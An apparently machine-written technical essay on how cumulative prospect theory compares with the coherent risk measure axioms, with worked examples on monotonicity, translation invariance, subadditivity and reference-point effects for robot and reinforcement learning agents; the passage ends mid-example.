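# Which coherence axioms cumulative prospect theory violates, and whether the violations make agents unsafe

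## The coherence axioms and the cumulative prospect theory formula

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain payoff into a single number, with larger numbers for more dangerous gambles. Expected loss and worst possible loss are two examples. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold, and engineers use them to decide which plans a robot may carry out. In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four axioms that a sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called any measure that satisfies all four "coherent".

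The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman set out cumulative prospect theory (CPT) in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) to describe how people choose between gambles, including choices that break the standard rules of rationality. In CPT, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more than gains, and distort probabilities. Computer scientists later turned this description into a goal for machines. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms for agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, so that they maximise CPT-value instead of average reward. The paper tests the algorithms on controlling traffic signals, where the aim is to satisfy human travellers.

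Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) violates several of the coherence axioms. Whether this makes a CPT agent unsafe depends on what each axiom prevents, which is easiest to see when the risk number is an amount of money someone has to pay.

### The axioms as rules for a deposit

Let X be a payoff, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, and let ρ(X) be its risk. Many engineering papers let X stand for a loss instead. Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris (2026) point out in *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* that this changes the signs in two of the axioms, monotonicity and translation invariance.

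Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, carried the axioms over from finance to robotics by imagining a regulator called the Robot Certification Agency. Suppose someone wants to send an autonomous car from one city to another. The trip has random costs, such as fuel, time, wear and perhaps a crash. Before the car may leave, the agency demands a cash deposit large enough to satisfy it that the owner can cover those costs. This deposit is the risk ρ(X). A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one for the worst possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone wanted to know which rules between these two are sensible. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, similarly define the risk of a financial position as the capital its holder must add before a supervisor will accept it.

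| Axiom | Condition | Rule for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≥ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | Ask no more for a robot that never does worse than another |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c | Lower the deposit by c for a certain payment of c; raise it by c for a certain fee of c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k ≥ 0 | Double the deposit when every payoff doubles |
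| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Ask no more for two robots together than for the two apart |
| Convexity | ρ(kX + (1 − k)Y) ≤ kρ(X) + (1 − k)ρ(Y) for k between 0 and 1 | Ask no more for a blend of two positions than the same blend of their deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) if X and Y rise and fall together | Give no discount for a second robot that fails whenever the first does |
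| Law invariance | ρ(X) = ρ(Y) if X and Y have the same probabilities of the same payoffs | Ask the same deposit for both |

The axioms in the first four rows define coherence. Majumdar and Pavone advocate those four plus comonotone additivity and law invariance. Convexity follows from homogeneity and subadditivity.

Monotonicity is easy to justify. If one car costs its owner less than another in both sunshine and rain, the agency should not require a larger deposit for it. Translation invariance makes the risk number an amount of money. If the owner must also pay a fixed toll of 10 whatever happens on the road, the agency should require exactly 10 more. It follows that ρ(X + ρ(X)) = 0, so once the owner has put down the deposit, no further deposit is needed.

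Judgments of positive homogeneity depend on how the multiplication is interpreted. Majumdar and Pavone treat it as a change of units, such as from dollars to cents, which makes the axiom trivial. Föllmer and Weber treat it as an increase in the size of the position. An acceptable position then stays acceptable at a thousand times its size, which they call questionable from a financial point of view. They prefer convex risk measures, a wider class that keeps monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity but drops homogeneity. For a measure that satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance, any two of convexity, homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third.

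Majumdar and Pavone illustrate subadditivity with a system of two robots. If one fails, the other can compensate, so the agency should ask for a deposit on the pair that is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits. Majumdar and Pavone also read the axiom as an argument for building redundancy into a system. They are less sure that it suits low-level control, where a humanoid cannot treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on target as separate tasks. Other writers object to the axiom on different grounds.

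Comonotone additivity limits the discount. Two payoffs X and Y are comonotone if they never move in opposite directions from one outcome to another, that is, if (X(s) − X(t))(Y(s) − Y(t)) ≥ 0 for all outcomes s and t. Two delivery robots that both slow down in rain and do well in sunshine have comonotone payoffs. Neither robot's gains offset the other's losses, so the agency should add their deposits. Law invariance means that risk depends only on how likely each payoff is, not on which outcome produces it. On a fair coin flip, a robot that loses 1 on heads and 10 on tails is as risky as one that loses 10 on heads and 1 on tails.

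In the finite setting that Majumdar and Pavone use, every coherent measure equals the worst expected loss over some set of probability models. An agent that minimises a coherent measure therefore, in effect, guards against errors in its own probabilities by preparing for the most damaging of the plausible alternatives. This is desirable in a robot whose map of the world may be wrong, and it gives engineers a reason, unrelated to deposits, to want coherence.

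### The claim that breaking the axioms is unsafe

Majumdar and Pavone warn that robots whose risk metrics fail some of the six axioms can act in ways that are "extremely unreasonable and arguably very unsafe". Roboticists took the proposal seriously. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of planning, control and verification, cites it as one of its two inspirations. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates the six axioms, with convexity in place of subadditivity, as a checklist for classes of risk measure.

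The warning depends on the premise that costs are sums of money, which Majumdar and Pavone number as axiom zero. They contrast monetary costs with the abstract penalties common in control engineering, such as the squared distance from a target. Homogeneity counts as a mere change of units only if costs have units, and a guaranteed fee of 10 can offset a deposit of 10 only if both are in the same currency. The reward of a reinforcement learning agent is often a score that a designer made up, so an engineer who wants to apply the deposit argument to it first has to say what a point of reward is worth.

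Their evidence consists of two worked examples. One concerns the mean-variance metric, popular in robotics, which adds a multiple of the variance to the expected loss. Under four equally likely disturbances, one controller has payoffs of −1, −2, −3 and −4, and a rival has −2, −2, −3 and −4. The first controller does better in one case and never does worse. Yet its expected loss of 2.5 and variance of 1.25 add up to 3.75, while the rival's 2.75 and 0.6875 add up to 3.4375. A robot that minimises the metric therefore picks the rival, because its lower variance outweighs its higher expected loss.

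That violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone's summary table lists law invariance as the only axiom mean-variance satisfies, but this seems to be a mistake, because adding a fixed cost shifts the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so translation invariance also holds. A metric can therefore handle fixed costs correctly and still lead to absurd choices.

The other example uses value at risk (VaR), the loss that an agent has at most a stated probability of exceeding. One option has payoffs of −1, −2 and −3 with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The alternative has payoffs of −1, −1.99 and −10 billion with the same probabilities. At the 30 per cent level, the first option has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1.99. A robot that minimises VaR therefore accepts a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. It does so because VaR doesn't measure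 the size of losses beyond the cut-off. Subadditivity, the only one of the six axioms that VaR violates, is about pooling risks, and this example pools none, so the violation is only indirectly connected to the robot's choice.

Neither example is about CPT. Majumdar and Pavone mention prospect theory only in their survey of related work, in a passage on people's aversion to unknown probabilities, and they don't test an agent that uses it. Their warning covers "some of these axioms" in general, so a separate argument is needed to show that CPT's particular violations lead to anything comparable.

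### The formula

CPT assigns a value V(X) to a gamble in two stages. A value function v converts each payoff, counted from the reference point, into a subjective value. A set of decision weights then takes the place that probabilities have in an ordinary average. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the value function is

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains,
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

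The exponent makes each further dollar count for slightly less than the one before, in both directions, so the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses. The factor 2.25 is loss aversion. The weights come from two probability weighting functions of the same shape:

- w+(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains,
- w−(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69) for losses.

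Both curves overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. A 1 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance gets about 45 per cent.

The theory is called "cumulative" because it applies these functions to cumulative probabilities. The original prospect theory of 1979 distorted the probability of each outcome separately, so it could favour a gamble that was worse in every respect. In the 1992 version, the weight of a loss is w− of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w− of the chance of doing strictly worse. The weight of a gain is w+ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w+ of the chance of doing strictly better. V(X) is the sum of weight times value over all outcomes. Using cumulative probabilities restored first-order stochastic dominance, so if one gamble gives at least as high a chance as another of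 reaching every payoff level, CPT never ranks it lower.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die roll. If the number is even, the player receives that many dollars, and if it is odd, the player pays that many. They give the result only in symbols; the numerical result below uses their parameters.

| Payoff | Chance of this payoff or a more extreme one of the same sign | Decision weight | v | Weight × v |
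|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/6 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |
| −3 | 1/3 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |

All six faces are equally likely, yet the extreme payoffs get more than twice the weight of the ones in between. The weighted values add up to about −1.4, so a CPT agent turns down a game that would earn it 50 cents on average. The weights themselves add up to about 0.87. They always add up to 1 for gambles with only gains or only losses, but they need not for mixed gambles, because gains and losses have separate weighting functions.

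*An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Wakker and Tversky, 1993) calls these features rank-dependence and sign-dependence. The weight of a state depends on how its payoff ranks among the others and on whether that payoff is a gain or a loss. Two gambles give each state the same weight if they are comonotone and their payoffs have the same sign in every state. Otherwise, combining them can change the weights as well as the payoffs.

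The certainty equivalent C(X) of a gamble X is the sure payoff, in dollars, that has the same CPT-value as X. It is useful because a CPT-value is not an amount of money, so nobody could pay it as a deposit. For example, X might be an even chance of losing $100 or losing nothing.

1. The value of the loss is −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −2.25 × 57.5 = −129.5. Losing nothing has value zero.
2. For the weight, 0.5^0.69 is about 0.620, and (0.620 + 0.620)^(1/0.69) is about 1.365. Dividing gives w−(0.5) ≈ 0.454.
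3. The CPT-value is 0.454 × (−129.5), or about −58.8.
4. A sure loss with that value solves 2.25 × c^0.88 = 58.8, which gives c ≈ 40.8. The certainty equivalent is therefore about −40.8.

Changing the sign gives a CPT risk of 40.8, in the same units as a deposit. A CPT agent would rather take this gamble than lose 45 for certain, even though the gamble's expected loss is 50. This preference for gambling when every option looks like a loss is one of the main patterns the theory was built to capture.

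The published parameters are medians of estimates fitted separately to each of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The fit is close for this gamble, for which the students' median cash equivalent was −42, but looser for mixed gambles. With these parameters, an even chance of losing 100 becomes acceptable only when the other outcome pays about 274, whereas the median student required only 202. Tversky and Kahneman describe the weighting curves as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. The formula therefore has the least support for rare disasters, which safety engineers worry about most.

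One argument against comparing CPT with the axioms at all comes from Vaidanis and colleagues, who hold that coherent measures and CPT "answer different modeling questions" because CPT ranks gambles by preference and a coherent measure scores exposure to loss. They would use CPT to model how people perceive outcomes, use a coherent measure where a system needs a guarantee against bad ones, and combine the two if necessary. This is sound advice for a designer, but an agent that maximises only CPT-value has no separate safety score. It is fair to ask what deposit that value implies, since the agent uses nothing else to decide which dangers to accept.

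### Conditional value at risk

The usual coherent risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, which is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. It satisfies every condition in the table of axioms. For the even chance of losing 100, the CVaR is 100 over the worst 5 per cent of cases and over the worst half. It is 66.7 over the worst three quarters, and over all cases it equals the expected loss of 50. CVaR is never below 50 for this gamble, whereas the CPT figure is 40.8. An agent that minimises CVaR, at any level, would therefore take the sure loss of 45 instead of the gamble.

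With a handful of discrete outcomes, the worst fraction can end partway through one of them. The definition in *Expected Shortfall* then counts only as much of that outcome's probability as is needed to fill the fraction. Several definitions that agree for continuous distributions give different values when individual outcomes have positive probability, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that coherence can then be lost. In Majumdar and Pavone's VaR example, the worst 30 per cent of the harmless option consists of the whole 20 per cent chance of losing 3 and a further 10 per cent from the chance of losing 2, so its CVaR is (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2)/0.3, or about 2.67. The CVaR of the ruinous option is about 6.7 billion.

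Any measure that satisfies all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms would have put the risk of the ruinous option at two billion or more. They cite a theorem that every such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and no CVaR is smaller than the expected loss, which here is two billion. VaR's failure of subadditivity is therefore indirectly linked to its failure to register the ruinous loss, because the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a measure that violates one of the axioms.

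CPT also rates the ruinous option as riskier than the harmless one. With the 1992 parameters, their CPT risks are about 2.1 billion and 1.75. In the mean-variance example, CPT picks the right controller because that controller dominates its rival. So an agent can break coherence axioms and still pass both of the tests that Majumdar and Pavone offer as evidence of danger. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024) lists CPT as lacking translation invariance and convexity. Neither test checks these properties, because neither involves a sure payment or a blend of two positions.

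## Which axioms cumulative prospect theory keeps and which it breaks

First-order stochastic dominance is the most important property that CPT shares with coherent measures. The proof is short and uses little of the CPT formula.

### First-order stochastic dominance

Suppose X dominates Y, so that for every level t, X has at least as high a chance as Y of paying more than t. Regrouping the terms of the CPT formula turns the CPT-value into a difference of two areas, one for gains and one for losses:

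V(X) = ∫ w+(P(v(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w−(P(v(X) < −z)) dz,

where both integrals run over z from 0 to infinity.

1. The value function v increases, so P(v(X) > z) is at least P(v(Y) > z) for every z.
2. The function w+ never decreases, so the first integral is at least as large for X as for Y.
3. X has no higher chance than Y of falling below any given level, so P(v(X) < −z) is at most P(v(Y) < −z).
4. The function w− never decreases, so the second integral is no larger for X than for Y. Subtracting gives V(X) ≥ V(Y).

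Lin (2013), in *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, proves monotonicity by essentially these steps. They require only that the three curves rise, and don't depend on the kink at zero, the S-shape of v or the difference between w+ and w−. If the curves rise strictly, a strictly better gamble gets a strictly higher value, because every payoff with positive probability then has positive weight. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1999), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, show that four conditions on preferences, including dominance, are together equivalent to CPT with a continuous value function.

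First-order dominance implies two of the axioms, monotonicity and law invariance. Monotonicity follows because a position that pays at least as much as another in every outcome dominates it. Law invariance follows because two positions with the same probabilities of the same payoffs dominate each other, so they have the same value.

### The separable weights of 1979

The original formula, from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), lacks this property because it weights each payoff's probability separately. Later writers extended it to any number of payoffs, so that a gamble's value is the sum of w(p) × v(x) over its payoffs.

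In a gamble with ten equally likely payoffs of 99.0, 99.1 and so on up to 99.9, each payoff has a probability of 0.1. The 1992 curve for gains gives that probability a weight of about 0.186, so the ten weights add up to about 1.86. The gamble's separable value is about 107, while a sure 100 has a value of 57.5. An agent that maximised separable value would therefore give up a sure 100 for a gamble that pays at most 99.9. It would even give up the sure 100 for ten equally likely, slightly different payoffs of about 50. In CPT the ten weights add up to exactly 1, so the original gamble's certainty equivalent lies between 99.0 and 99.9.

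The separable formula is also discontinuous. As the ten payoffs approach 100, the gamble's value stays near 107, but once they all equal 100 they merge into a single certain payoff and the value drops to 57.5. Mononen (2025), in *An Axiomatization of Prospect Theory*, accounts for this by requiring monotonicity and continuity in payoffs only among gambles with the same list of probabilities, and interprets that list as a frame through which people look at a gamble. Mononen also lists recent theoretical and empirical papers that still use the separable version, so an engineer who borrows "prospect theory" from the literature should check which formula it is. Kahneman and Tversky's theory had an editing phase, in which people reorganise and simplify their options before evaluating them. Somebody who rounded all ten payoffs to 100 in that phase would not make the mistake, but an algorithm that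 only maximises the formula has no such phase.

Separable weights violate dominance for any nonlinear w. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) shows that if each weight depends only on its own probability and the weights always sum to one, then w(p) = p. Merging the first two of three payoffs with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q leaves the third weight and the total unchanged, so w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q). The only increasing function that satisfies this and gives certainty a weight of one is w(p) = p. A theory that distorts probabilities without violating dominance must therefore let the weights depend on something else too, and in CPT they also depend on how a payoff ranks among the others.

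### Two numbers from one formula

Whether CPT satisfies the other axioms depends on which number we call the risk. The simplest candidate is minus the CPT-value. A sure gain of 100 has a CPT-value of 57.5, and a sure gain of 200 has a CPT-value of 105.9. Two sure gains of 100 would therefore have risks of −57.5 each, or −115.1 in total, but a risk of −105.9 when combined. The combined risk is larger, so subadditivity fails even though nothing is uncertain. It fails only because the second hundred adds less value than the first.

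CPT risk, which is minus the certainty equivalent, doesn't have this defect. A sure 100 has a CPT risk of −100 and a sure 200 has a CPT risk of −200, so the risk of combined sure payments equals the sum of their separate risks.

The two numbers also differ on positive homogeneity, which C satisfies and V does not. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number k changes neither the order of the payoffs nor their signs, so every decision weight stays the same. With the 1992 exponents, v(kx) = k^0.88 × v(x), so V(kX) = k^0.88 × V(X). Doubling the stakes therefore multiplies the CPT-value by only 1.84. Converting back into money undoes the exponent, so C(kX) = k × C(X). For example, an even chance of losing 100 has a CPT risk of 40.8, and an even chance of losing 100,000 has a CPT risk of 40,800.

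This works because gains and losses have the same exponent. If the exponents differ, homogeneity still holds for gambles with only gains or only losses, but it fails for mixed ones. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) lists published estimates that include a pair of 0.89 for gains and 0.92 for losses. With those exponents and the other 1992 parameters, an agent accepts an even chance of winning 3 or losing 1, but refuses an even chance of winning 30,000 or losing 10,000. It needs the possible gain to be about 2.7 times the possible loss when the loss is 1, and about 3.7 times when the loss is 10,000.

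*The utility function under Prospect Theory* (al-Nowaihi, Bradley and Dhami, 2010) notes that Tversky and Kahneman chose power functions with homogeneity in mind but did not formally prove the connection. *A note on the utility function under prospect theory* (al-Nowaihi, Bradley and Dhami, 2008) shows that homogeneity and loss aversion hold together exactly when the two exponents are equal and w+ and w− are the same function. Homogeneity alone cannot require identical weighting functions, because the weights do not change with scale, so that requirement must come from the paper's loss-aversion condition. The 1992 parameters fail the joint condition because they use 0.61 in one weighting function and 0.69 in the other, but they still satisfy homogeneity.

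### Properties of the ranking and properties of the number

Minus the CPT-value and CPT risk rank all gambles in the same order, so an agent that minimises one makes the same choices as an agent that minimises the other, even though only one of the two measures violates subadditivity for two sure payments. Cubing CVaR, which is a coherent measure, also preserves the order of gambles. Risks of 2 and 3, for example, become 8 and 27. The cubed measure violates translation invariance, homogeneity and subadditivity, but an agent that minimised it would make the same choices as before. We therefore can't infer that an agent will behave strangely just because the measure it minimises violates an axiom.

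The exact value of the risk number matters when someone calculates with it. For example, the owner of two robots might hold 100 in reserve and allow each robot a risk of up to 50. This makes sense only if the risk of the pair is at most the sum of the two risks. The deposit rule for guaranteed payments also uses the number in a calculation, which requires translation invariance.

Other properties belong to the ranking, so relabelling doesn't change them. These include first-order dominance and the rule that multiplying all stakes by the same factor never reverses a choice. *A simple preference foundation of cumulative prospect theory with power utility* (Wakker and Zank, 2002) uses a scaling condition of this kind, constant proportional risk aversion, to derive CPT with power functions from preferences alone. Adding the same sure payment to both options can reverse a CPT agent's choice, and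 this is also a property of the ranking.

CPT violates second-order stochastic dominance for both losses and gains. One gamble dominates another in this sense if everyone who maximises expected utility with a concave utility function likes it at least as much, so a sure payment dominates every gamble with the same average. Among losses, a CPT agent prefers an even chance of losing 100 to a sure loss of 50. Among gains, the agent values a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 at about 3.7, so it would turn down a sure 3 for a gamble that pays 1 on average.

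No relabelling of the CPT-value can fix this failure and satisfy all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms. Every measure that satisfies them is an average of CVaRs, and it respects second-order dominance because each CVaR does. An agent that minimises such a measure would never prefer the even chance of losing 100 to the sure loss of 50. *Stochastic Dominance and Cumulative Prospect Theory* instead generalises second-order dominance to fit S-shaped value functions, inverse S-shaped weights and loss aversion. The generalised condition is useful for testing whether people behave as CPT predicts, but it gives no reason to think that the original condition was too strict for a machine.

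CPT also violates preference for diversification. Suppose one position loses 100 if a coin lands heads, and another loses 100 if it lands tails. Each has a certainty equivalent of −40.8 for a CPT agent. A half-and-half blend of the two loses 50 for sure, so the agent prefers either position to the blend.

Zhang and colleagues also study the CPT-based shortfall, which is the smallest sure amount that must be added to a position to raise its CPT-value to zero. It satisfies translation invariance by construction, but it can rank positions differently from CPT. The even chance of losing 100 has a shortfall of about 73, and the sure loss of 45 has a shortfall of 45. An agent that minimised the shortfall would therefore take the sure loss, while a CPT agent would take the gamble.

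### A published list of kept and broken axioms

Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, trained agents to cross grids with obstacles by optimising a CPT-based cost. They state that the CPT-value satisfies monotonicity and positive homogeneity, but that nonlinear weighting usually makes it violate translation invariance and subadditivity.

Three of the four verdicts are right. The verdict on homogeneity is true of CPT risk with equal exponents, but not of the CPT-value that they define. Their definition allows any monotone utility functions that satisfy a few technical conditions, and their experiments use |x|^0.88 for both gains and losses, so doubling a cost multiplies its CPT-value by 1.84. For support they cite a 2013 conference paper by Kun Lin and Steven Marcus. In a chapter with the same title in his dissertation of that year, Lin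 proves homogeneity for the linear utilities u+(x) = x and u−(x) = x. The assumption of linearity seems to have been lost by the time they cited the result.

Their explanation for the broken axioms, nonlinear weighting, is also incomplete. Adding 100 to a sure 100 raises its CPT-value by only 48.4, so translation invariance fails even without weighting. Nonlinear weighting does explain the violations in Lin's setting, where the utility functions are linear.

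Ramasubramanian and colleagues state the axioms for costs, which their agent minimises, but their formula evaluates positive costs with u+ and w+, the CPT functions for gains, instead of u− and w−, the functions for losses. When every cost is positive, minimising their formula is still the same as maximising the CPT-value of the corresponding losses, except that it uses w+ instead of w−. In their grids every step costs at least 1 and the utility functions include no loss aversion, so the only consequence is a weighting exponent of 0.61 instead of the 1992 model's 0.69. If some steps had brought savings and the designers had added the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, it would have applied to the savings instead of the costs.

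A follow-up paper, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), switches to maximising rewards, so gains are again treated as gains, but it keeps the axioms as they were for costs. Under its subadditivity condition, two rewards together are worth at most the sum of their separate values, whereas under a coherent measure they are worth at least that sum.

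These agents calculate values one step at a time, so their choices can depend on whether their designer used CPT-values or certainty equivalents, even though both rank single gambles identically. In the recursion that Ramasubramanian and colleagues use, the CPT-value of the later steps enters the calculation for the earlier step as if it were a cost. Leaving discounting aside, a sure cost of 100 becomes 57.5 at the step where it occurs and 35.4 one step earlier, because the agent applies the exponent twice. With certainty equivalents, it would stay at 100.

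### Which part causes which failure

We can trace the failures to parts of the formula by starting with expected payoff, where v(x) = x and probabilities are ordinary, and adding one part at a time. Before any part is added, CPT risk is minus the expected payoff and satisfies every axiom. The examples below all use CPT risk, with payoffs measured from a reference point of zero.

Moving the reference point along a straight-line value function changes no choice by itself. The reference point matters because the value function's kink and change of curvature, and the switch between weighting functions, all occur there. It can also break homogeneity through these features if it is a fixed nonzero amount, such as a target of 50, because doubling every payoff doesn't double its distance from the target.

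The kink that loss aversion puts in the value function preserves homogeneity but breaks additivity. With loss aversion as the only distortion, a sure 100 has a risk of −100, and an even chance of losing 200 or nothing has a risk of 100. Combined, they give an even chance of winning or losing 100, which has a risk of 27.8, although the separate risks sum to zero. This violates translation invariance, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, the last because a sure payment is comonotone with everything. But a value function with only this kink is concave, so the agent still respects second-order dominance, likes to diversify and never seeks risk.

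The curvature of the value function v breaks subadditivity. If the exponent of 0.88 is the only distortion, an even chance of losing 100 has a risk of 45.5, which is less than the expected loss of 50. Two positions, one that loses 100 on heads and one that loses 100 on tails, then have separate risks that add up to 91, but a combined risk of 100. Translation invariance fails even among gains, where v is concave. Adding 100 to both outcomes of an even chance of 0 or 100 raises the certainty equivalent from 45.5 to 149.0, when translation invariance requires 145.5.

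The weighting function for losses has almost the same effect on the heads-and-tails pair, since w−(0.5) ≈ 0.454 gives each position a risk of 45.4. An example for w+ is a pair of tickets in a raffle where only one ticket wins the prize of 100 and each has a 10 per cent chance. If w+ is the only distortion, each ticket is worth 18.6 and the pair 26.1, well below the sum of 37.2.

The violations of subadditivity come only from the optimistic half of each weighting function. Diecidue and Wakker describe rank-dependent weights as attention, which a pessimist directs to the worst outcomes and an optimist to the best. Tversky and Kahneman's curves combine the two attitudes. Their extra weight on rare, severe losses is pessimistic, and CVaR also puts extra weight on the worst cases. The optimistic halves give rare gains too much weight and likely losses too little. This fits a result of Zhang and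 colleagues, who write losses as positive numbers. Converted to payoffs, their conditions for a convex shortfall include a value function that is concave for losses as well as gains, and weighting functions that are pessimistic throughout. All the weighting estimates in their survey have the inverse S-shape, so these failures are not specific to the 1992 parameters.

Translation invariance depends on w+ and w− together. While all payoffs stay on one side of zero, the weights sum to one, so adding a fixed payment changes the gamble's value by exactly that amount. Invariance can fail when the payment moves outcomes across zero, because the agent then switches functions. The switch makes no difference if w−(p) = 1 − w+(1 − p), which at p = 0.5 requires the two weights to sum to 1, but in the 1992 model they sum to about 0.87, as in the die game.

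In the table, "no" means that the part does not break the property on its own. The other entries name a kind of case in which it does. Subadditivity and convexity share a row because they are equivalent for any positively homogeneous measure, and CPT risk is positively homogeneous when the exponents are equal.

| Property of CPT risk | Reference point | Kink at zero | Curvature of v | w+ | w− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
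| Monotonicity, law invariance, first-order dominance | no | no | no | no | no |
| Positive homogeneity | only with another part, if not at zero | no | mixed gambles, if exponents differ | no | no |
| Translation invariance, comonotone additivity | only with another part | payoffs that cross zero | gains and losses alike | payoffs that cross zero | payoffs that cross zero |
| Subadditivity, convexity | only with another part | gains combined with losses | losses | rare gains | likely losses |
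| Second-order dominance, diversification preference | only with another part | no | losses | rare gains | likely losses |

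## Adding a fixed amount to every outcome

A CPT agent values an even chance of losing 100 at −40.8, so it prefers this gamble to a sure loss of 50. Adding 100 to every outcome turns the sure loss into a sure gain of 50 and the gamble into an even chance of winning 100. No outcome is a loss any more, so the agent uses w+ and the concave half of the value function instead of w− and the convex half.

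1. The weight of the winning outcome is w+(0.5) ≈ 0.421.
2. The value of winning 100 is 57.5, so the CPT-value of the gamble is about 24.2.
3. A sure gain of about 37.4 has the same value.

The agent now takes the sure 50. If translation invariance held, the gamble would be worth −40.8 + 100 = 59.2, and the agent would still choose it.

| Criterion | Sure loss of 50 | Even chance of losing 100 | Sure gain of 50 | Even chance of winning 100 |
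|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent under CPT (higher is better) | −50 | −40.8 | 50 | 37.4 |
| Expected payoff (higher is better) | −50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5 per cent (lower is better) | 50 | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 75 per cent (lower is better) | 50 | 66.7 | −50 | −33.3 |

The sure option has the better CVaR both before and after the fixed amount is added, while the two options have equal expected payoffs both times. If the sure loss is 45 instead of 50, the sure option also has the higher expected payoff both times, but the CPT agent still gambles before the addition and chooses the sure option after it.

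Adding an amount to every outcome has the same effect as lowering the reference point by that amount. In this choice, the agent gambles if the addition is less than about 25, a quarter of the stake, and takes the sure option if it is more. With 25 added, the options are a sure loss of 25 and an even chance of winning 25 or losing 75, and both have a CPT-value of about −38.

The pattern of caution with gains and gambling with losses can reverse when the chance of the large outcome is small. Ramasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a sure 500 against a 10 per cent chance of 5,000, and state that people take the sure gain but gamble when the same amounts are losses. With the 1992 parameters, a CPT agent does the opposite because it overweights small probabilities. It values the 10 per cent chance of winning 5,000 at about 740 and the 10 per cent chance of losing 5,000 at about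 −670. Moving the reference point by the full 5,000 reverses neither choice, but raising it to 500 reverses the first, since the gamble then carries a 90 per cent chance of a loss.

### Consequences for an agent

A reinforcement learning agent's return is the total of the rewards or costs it collects over an episode. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) describes applying the CPT formula to the total cost of a task, or to a discounted total when the task has no end. Whoever designs the reward scale therefore also chooses a reference point, whether or not they mean to.

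A delivery robot might have to choose between a road with a certain delay of 50 minutes and a road with an equal chance of no delay and a 100-minute delay. If the designer scores the robot by minutes of delay, every delay is a loss and a CPT robot takes the unreliable road. It takes the reliable road if the designer instead scores it by minutes left before a 100-minute deadline, even though the roads and the customer are the same. A risk-neutral robot would make the same choice under either score. So would a robot that minimises CVaR or the CPT-based shortfall, since both measures are translation-invariant.

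This comparison assumes that the constant is added once per episode. A bonus at every step rewards longer episodes, which can change even a risk-neutral agent's policy.

An agent that has fallen behind its reference point also accepts bets it would otherwise refuse. At the reference point, loss aversion makes a CPT agent turn down a 50/50 bet to win or lose 50. Suppose it has already lost 50 and still measures outcomes from where it started. Refusing the bet leaves it at −50, while accepting gives it an even chance of finishing at 0 or −100, which it values the same as a sure −40.8. It therefore accepts, and would pay a fee of 7 to do so.

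Such an agent most values the even-money bet that is just large enough to clear its deficit. If it is 50 behind and loses that bet, it is 100 behind, and because CPT risk is positively homogeneous, its next decision is the same problem at twice the size. An agent that considers one bet at a time and never updates its reference point will therefore double its stake after every loss. Ten losses in a row turn a deficit of 50 into one of 51,200. If the agent instead moved its reference point to its current position after each loss, it would refuse all of these bets.

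Someone who controls the reference point can exploit the agent without tossing a coin.

1. The agent owes 41 for certain and counts from zero. It swaps this debt for an even chance of losing 100, which it values at −40.8.
2. The controller lowers the reference point to −100. The agent now treats the same gamble as an even chance of gaining 100, worth 37.4. It therefore accepts a sure payoff of 38 above the new reference point, which is a sure loss of 62.

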